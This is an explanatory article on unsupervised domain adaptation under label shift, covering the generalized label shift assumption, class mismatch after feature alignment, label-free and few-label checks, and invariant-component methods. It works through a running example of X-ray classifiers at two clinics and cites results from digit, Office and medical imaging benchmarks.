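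Another reply is that networks seldom permute whole classes when source and target inputs look alike. A network trained on USPS gives similar features to similar images, so most MNIST 7s land near USPS 7s before any alignment. On the subsampled task, the most common label from the network without adaptation was correct for nine of the ten digits. The exception was 9, which it most often labelled as 4. DANN classified most 9s correctly, so alignment moved the one badly misplaced class to the right region.

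This is good evidence about digits, but the result depends on which features a network finds first, and general resemblance between the images is not enough. The X-rays from the two clinics might look alike to a radiologist, and the scanner could still be easier to learn than the mark. The first clinic's labels alone do not favor either feature. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues' bound for their cap on density ratios turns resemblance into a guarantee, but only where inputs of the same class connect the two populations.

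### Class mismatch measured after alignment

A digit's source and target error rates can differ by no more than its class mismatch, so the target error rates in the 2020 paper can be used to estimate a minimum mismatch for each digit on the subsampled transfer from USPS to MNIST. The paper doesn't give the source error rates by digit, but if they were small, the largest mismatch was at least about 82% without adaptation (for the digit 9), 37% with DANN (for 3), 18% with IWDAN (for 7) and 7% with the true weights (also for 7).

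Weighted alignment greatly reduced the mismatch, and using the true weights reduced it further, so on digits, when the marginals matched, the classes mostly did too. Most of the remaining errors are between digits that look alike, such as 7s labelled as 9 and 3s labelled as 5, so similar classes are partly mixed up rather than permuted. A screening classifier could make the same kind of error, since early disease can look much like good health.

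The class mismatch looks worse on the larger images. With the true weights, the weighted source and the target have the same class frequencies, so the first term of Luo and Ren's bound is zero and the average class mismatch is at least the target error minus the weighted source error. On the subsampled tasks, IWDAN with the true weights misclassified 38% of target images on VisDA, 16% on Office-31 and 39% on Office-Home. If the networks fitted their source images almost perfectly, the average mismatch between a class's source and target features was at least about as large as these errors, and better weight estimates could not have removed it.

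These figures don't show how much of the mismatch was hidden behind matching marginals, because the paper doesn't report the divergence between the feature marginals for these networks. Training may have left the marginals apart, in which case a good discriminator would have detected the difference. Reporting the divergence next to the mismatch for each class would show how often spurious matches occur, and benchmarks have the target labels needed to measure that mismatch.

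### What several source populations add

With one source and no target labels, only an assumption can rule out mixed-up classes. Labelled data from several sources can test part of that assumption. Wu, Chen and colleagues, like Gong and colleagues before them, look for predictive features that satisfy GLS across every population, which they call conditionally invariant components. A standard method penalises the encoder when the features of a class are distributed differently in different labelled sources. If a third clinic assigned its patients to scanners at random, this penalty would lead the encoder to drop the scanner as a feature and keep the mark.

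The components also help when a network aligns further features with the target. Suppose opacities are known to be conditionally invariant, occurring in 80% of diseased and 5% of healthy patients. In the scanner example, the weights of 0.6 and 1.4 imply an opacity in 57.5% of the second clinic's patients, but the staff would find one in 27.5%. In the case with 60% errors, the opacity rate is 27.5% in both populations, so the rate alone does not reveal the errors, but the combination of opacity and region does. In the disease region, 80% of the weighted source patients have an opacity, compared with 5% of the second clinic's patients there, who are all healthy. The paper's method, JointDIP, therefore aligns the learned features jointly with the invariant components, and the paper proves, for a class of causal models, that this makes label flipping less likely.

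The same components give a lower bound on another classifier's target error without any target labels. When two classifiers disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong. At the second clinic, the scanner classifier and a classifier based on opacities disagree on 90.5% of patients. The opacity classifier's worst-class error is 20% at the first clinic, so under GLS its error at the second is at most 20%. The scanner classifier must therefore be wrong about at least 70.5% of patients there.

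The argument depends on the opacities also being invariant at the second clinic, which data from the source clinics cannot prove. If every source clinic used scanner A for its diseased patients, the scanner would pass the test too. Wu, Chen and colleagues also note that classifiers built only on invariant components are often not the most accurate, because requiring invariance discards features that would help on the target.

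Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, study when the target's joint distribution of inputs and classes can be identified. They model the inputs as an invertible function of hidden variables whose distributions vary between populations. Their first theorem recovers the hidden variables relevant to the label, up to an invertible transformation, if the populations vary enough. This condition requires 2n + m + 1 populations, where n is the number of hidden variables and m is the number of direct connections among them and the label. For example, ten hidden variables with fifteen connections would require 36 populations. They add that recovering the relevant variables as a block is often not enough for adaptation, because one must also know which of them cause the label and which are its effects.

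## Checking a trained representation with a few target labels

Without target labels, the second clinic's staff can check whether a discriminator separates the weighted source features from the target features, and whether the confusion-matrix equations give plausible class weights. Both checks are reasonable for an unadapted encoder, because GLS implies that the weighted source and target marginals match and that the weights are nonnegative. After weighted adversarial training, passing them is almost no evidence of GLS, because training changes the encoder until the discriminator fails, and an exact match makes the equations return whatever weights training used.

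Passing the check is strong evidence for GLS only if features that violate GLS would probably fail it. Suppose the staff initially put the probability of GLS at 50%, and that features pass 95% of the time if they satisfy GLS and 30% of the time if they violate it (invented rates). A pass then raises the probability of GLS to 76%. If alignment makes violating features pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%.

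Testing on new unlabelled patients with a new discriminator would reveal features that match only on the training sample. It would not detect an encoder that outputs the scanner instead of the disease, because that encoder's features match across the whole population. But if the test finds a difference beyond sampling error, GLS does not hold.

### Running the checks before adaptation

The same checks are more useful on features frozen before adaptation, since nobody trained those features to make the clinics look alike. Suppose a pretrained network's features encode both the scanner and the mark that the disease leaves in the lung. At the first clinic the mark occurs only with scanner A, and at the second only with scanner B. No class weights can make these populations match, and a discriminator separates them perfectly. The staff learn that GLS is false for these features and that alignment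 will have to discard the mark or the scanner, but not which one. Either choice would pass the checks after training.

Frozen features can also pass the check when GLS is false. A network trained on the first clinic's labels might encode only which scanner was used, because the scanner separates that clinic's classes perfectly. Class weights of 0.6 and 1.4 would then match the feature marginals. A network pretrained on other images is less likely to have discarded the mark. If its features pass, the staff can reweight its outputs and skip alignment.

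### Choosing a medical model without target labels

Hospitals also need label-free checks to choose among trained models. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 models on brain MRI, chest X-rays and retinal images, using ten adaptation methods, including DANN and CDAN. For each of 11 transfers between datasets or imaging techniques, they chose a model using 13 "validators", which are formulas that score a model without target labels. Source-Risk, for example, scores a model by its source error, and InfoMax gives better scores to models whose target predictions are confident and spread over the classes.

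Training usually produced a good model. The best model for each transfer, chosen with target labels, averaged 84.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 87.5% for training on labelled target data. But even the most successful validator on each transfer chose a model averaging 6.4 points below the best, and identifying that validator also requires target labels. The gap was largest, at 10.6 points, for the transfer from a general chest X-ray collection to a children's collection. Pneumonia occurs in 23% of the general images and 73% of the children's, the widest difference in class frequencies in the benchmark, though the patients' ages differ too.

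Source-Risk and InfoMax can't distinguish the mark encoder from the scanner encoder, because both encoders allow a classifier with no source errors and give confident predictions, one split 30:70 and the other 70:30.

A companion paper, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), combines the validators. Each validator picks one model per adaptation method. The procedure averages these models' probabilities for every target image, takes the most likely class as a reference label, and selects the model whose predictions best match these labels. Over seven transfers, this cut the average gap to the best model from 9.3 points for the best single validator to 6.4. The procedure works only if the models the validators pick mostly get each image right. If most of them relied on the scanner, the reference labels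 would be wrong and the procedure would select a model that also relied on it.

In the larger benchmark, Xiong and colleagues also tried using a small number of target labels to make the choice, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Counting errors class by class

The error bounds depend on the features only through the rates at which each class receives each prediction, so these are the rates to check first. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of diseased patients at the first clinic, and 40% at the second because of its scanner. If doctors diagnose patients at the second clinic until they have found 50 with the disease, the classifier would miss about 20 of them, compared with 10 expected under GLS. The standard error of the miss rate under GLS is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 5.7 points, so the 20-point difference is about 3.5 standard errors. If GLS held, 20 or more misses would occur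 in about one sample in a thousand.

At a prevalence of 30%, finding 50 diseased patients takes about 167 randomly chosen patients, or about 200 to be 95% sure of reaching 50. The staff can't save work by diagnosing only the flagged patients, because that sample leaves out the diseased patients who weren't flagged. The roughly 117 healthy patients in a random sample of 167 give the false alarm rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

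The same diagnoses test the estimated class weights, which with this scanner imply a prevalence of 22%.

| Quantity | Expected from GLS and the weights | Actual, with the new scanner | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% | 3.5 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Prevalence | 22% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Overall error | 8.3% | 15.5% | 3.4 |

The overall error is nearly as sensitive as the miss rate here, but it would hide a failure in which false alarms fell as misses rose.

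Smaller failures take many more labels to detect. If the scanner raised the miss rate only to 30%, a test at the 5% level with 50 diseased patients would detect the increase less than half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 155 diseased patients, or more than 500 patients in all. Passing the test also gives limited reassurance, since 10 misses among 50 diseased patients are compatible with miss rates from about 10% to 34%.

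The rarest class determines how many target labels a random sample needs. In AIBL, one of the brain MRI collections that Xiong and colleagues used, 78 of 555 people have Alzheimer's disease, so a random sample would need about 356 people to include 50 with the disease. For Office-Home's 65 classes, 50 labels per class would come to 3,250, which is most of the images in an average-sized collection among its four.

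A few target labels are enough to reveal swapped classes. The scanner classifier makes no errors at the first clinic and is wrong about every patient at the second, so a single diagnosis from the second clinic contradicts GLS. Even if the classifier's worst-class error were 20%, the probability of five wrong predictions in a row under GLS would be at most 0.03%. In the example where the weights are correct but the classifier is wrong about 60% of patients, ten diagnoses would reveal six errors on average. Under GLS, a classifier with a worst-class error of 20% would make six or more errors with probability at most 0.6%. For the ten digits, one labelled image per predicted digit would usually expose a swapped pair.

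### Comparing whole feature distributions within a class

One classifier's prediction rates cannot establish GLS, which concerns every classifier on the features. In the earlier example with scores, the classifier misses 20% of diseased patients at both clinics, so comparing error rates does not reveal that their scores are distributed differently. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the shares of the two groups below each score and uses the largest difference. Here the largest difference is at a score of 0.6, with 40% of the first clinic's diseased patients below it and all of the second's. With ten diseased patients from the second clinic and many from the first, any difference above 41 points is significant at the 5% level, and this one is at least 60.

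Networks produce hundreds of features, which call for other tests. One uses the maximum mean discrepancy between the two clinics' diseased patients:

1. Compute the discrepancy between the two groups.
2. Pool the groups, redraw at random which patients count as the second clinic's, and compute the discrepancy again. Repeat this a thousand times.
3. Reject GLS if fewer than 5% of the redrawn values are as large as the original.

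The first clinic's patients should be ones the network did not train on, since it may treat its training examples differently.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Tasche finds this attractive because it gives familiar measures of how similar two distributions are, such as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the groups apart. If the staff set aside 25 of the second clinic's 50 diseased patients for scoring, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.06 when the groups are alike, so it would have to exceed about 0.6 to count against GLS.

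These tests are stricter than counting errors, and can reject GLS because of harmless differences between domains, such as a difference in noise level that the classifier ignores. The staff need them if they plan to move the threshold or train a new classifier on the same features.

### Measuring the target error directly

With target labels, the staff can also compare classifiers without testing GLS. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) includes a guarantee for this purpose and calls the direct comparison essential whenever a method spends target labels on estimating how the classes have changed. The staff first fix a baseline, such as the network without adaptation, and a list of H candidates. They then diagnose u random patients who played no part in choosing these classifiers. For each candidate, d is its error rate on these patients minus the baseline's. With probability at least 1 −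 δ, every candidate's true error exceeds the baseline's by at most

d + √(2 · ln(H/δ) / u).

The guarantee requires a random sample but makes no assumption about how the populations differ, so it needs a large sample to be precise. For ten candidates, 167 patients and δ = 5%, the margin is 25 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 4,200 patients.

The margin allows for the worst case, and two classifiers that mostly agree can be compared with far fewer labels. If they disagree on 20% of patients, the standard error of the difference in their error rates is at most 3.5 points with 167 patients. The staff would need to diagnose only the 33 or so on whom the classifiers disagree, because on everyone else both are right or both are wrong.

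This comparison is enough to choose a classifier today. Testing GLS helps later, because if GLS holds and the scanner stays the same, a change in prevalence requires only new class weights.

### Components that stay invariant across several sources

A clinic without target labels may have labelled data from several other clinics, which it can use to look for conditionally invariant components. Wu, Chen and colleagues start from the standard method, the conditional invariant penalty (CIP), which trains an encoder and a classifier to minimise

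average source error + λ · average distance between a class's feature distributions in two sources,

where the second average runs over all classes and all pairs of sources. The distance is the squared difference between the class means or the maximum mean discrepancy. Since every source has labels, the staff can check the invariance on held-out source data. Extending it to the target remains an assumption.

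For a simple model with a linear encoder and Gaussian noise, a theorem gives the number of sources that makes that assumption reasonable. The class means can shift between populations, but only along d fixed directions. The number of sources must grow at least in proportion to d for them to cover the target's shifts with high probability. The guarantee doesn't cover a target whose class means shift in a direction that no source's did.

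A weighted version also corrects the class frequencies. It solves the confusion-matrix equations with the CIP classifier, once for each source, and then retrains with the estimated weights and the same penalty. The target error is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the average weighted source error
- the largest error in any class weight, averaged over the sources
- the largest remaining difference between source and target in how often a class receives a given prediction, over all classifiers in the family

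Wu, Chen and colleagues see no reason to repeat the procedure with the new classifier. That classifier would probably be less accurate on the sources, which would make the equations less stable, and nothing suggests that its features would be more invariant.

Ng and colleagues separate the hidden variables that cause the label from its effects and from the other causes of those effects. In their example of recognising horses, the head is a defining feature and a saddle is an effect of the horse's presence. The distinction matters because a change in the causes needs a different correction from a change in the label's frequency. Their theory assumes sufficiently varied sources, an invertible map from hidden variables to images, and a single causal graph shared by all populations, whereas a labelled audit needs none of these assumptions.

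### Detecting failure with an invariant classifier

A classifier h_inv built on invariant components can reveal that another classifier h fails on the target. If the class frequencies are the same in source and target, Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that

ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) − 2 · ε_S(h_inv) + (target disagreement − source disagreement),

where disagreement is the share of patients who receive different predictions from h and h_inv. In the scanner example, suppose that 50% of patients are diseased at both clinics. The opacity classifier is wrong about 12.5% of patients at each. It disagrees with the scanner classifier on 12.5% of patients at the first clinic and 87.5% at the second, so the bound is 0 − 25 + 87.5 − 12.5 = 50%. The scanner classifier's true error is 100%.

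The simpler bound from the previous section is the target disagreement minus the invariant classifier's error. It is always at least as strong, and here it gives 75%.

Both bounds are weak when the invariant classifier is inaccurate. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore also apply their bound to just the inputs on which that classifier is confident. They state their corollary for any subset of inputs, but it holds only if the invariant components define the subset, as they do in the experiments. For example, suppose the staff chose the patients on scanner B who have no opacity. At the first clinic these patients are all healthy and the opacity classifier is always right about them, but at the second they are all diseased and it is always wrong.

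Wu, Chen and colleagues tested the bound on two tasks with label-flipping features. On digits, a white bar in the corner went mostly with one class in some populations and mostly with the other class in the rest, including the target. The invariant classifier was about 90% accurate, and the bound closely matched the true accuracy of a network trained by ordinary alignment. It showed that a heavy alignment penalty could make the network rely on the bar. On synthetic data, the invariant classifier was only about 82% accurate, and the bound was too loose to be useful on the whole target. On the inputs where that classifier was most confident, the bound put the aligned network's accuracy below 50% for some penalties, which exposed the flip. They suggest asking experts to look at the confident cases where the classifiers disagree, which would take only a few labels.

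### How invariant components performed

The table gives target accuracy (%) from the same paper. Alignment matches unweighted marginals, and JointDIP matches them jointly with the invariant components. Plain training and alignment use one source in the synthetic, digit and face tests and all sources in the others.

| Test | Plain training | Alignment | CIP | JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, flipped features | 58.9 | 34.5 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
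| Digits, flipped white bar | 87.8 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| Smiling faces, flipped open mouth | 77.7 | 82.0 | 76.6 | 87.3 |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 70.3 | 81.2 | 71.1 | 82.7 |
| Infographics, furniture or mammal | 64.7 | 75.9 | 64.9 | 66.0 |

JointDIP did best where Wu, Chen and colleagues had added a feature that flips. They had also chosen the single source to make alignment vulnerable to that feature. On tumour images, which they did not alter, JointDIP beat alignment by 1.5 points, but the results varied by several points between runs. CIP was barely better than plain training there, perhaps because three source hospitals are too few. On infographics, alignment was well ahead, though its accuracy varied by almost 10 points between runs.

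One of the synthetic results for the weighted method is also weaker than it looks. With 10% of the target in one class, weighted CIP reached 90.4% accuracy on the target, compared with 75.7% for plain CIP. But its accuracy on the balanced sources was only 50.3%, so it was probably assigning almost every example to the common class, and assigning all of them to that class would score 90% on the target.

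The tumour data also show how a labelled sample can mislead. The hospital's 600,000 unlabelled image patches came from different slides than its 85,000 labelled ones, and far fewer of them contained tumour. JointDIP's accuracy on the labelled patches was 82.7% when it trained on the unlabelled patches, and 91.9% when it trained on the labelled patches without their labels. An audit on the labelled patches would therefore not have measured performance on the hospital's other slides. Patches from one slide also resemble each other, so 50 tumour patches from two or three slides are much weaker evidence than 50 diseased patients.
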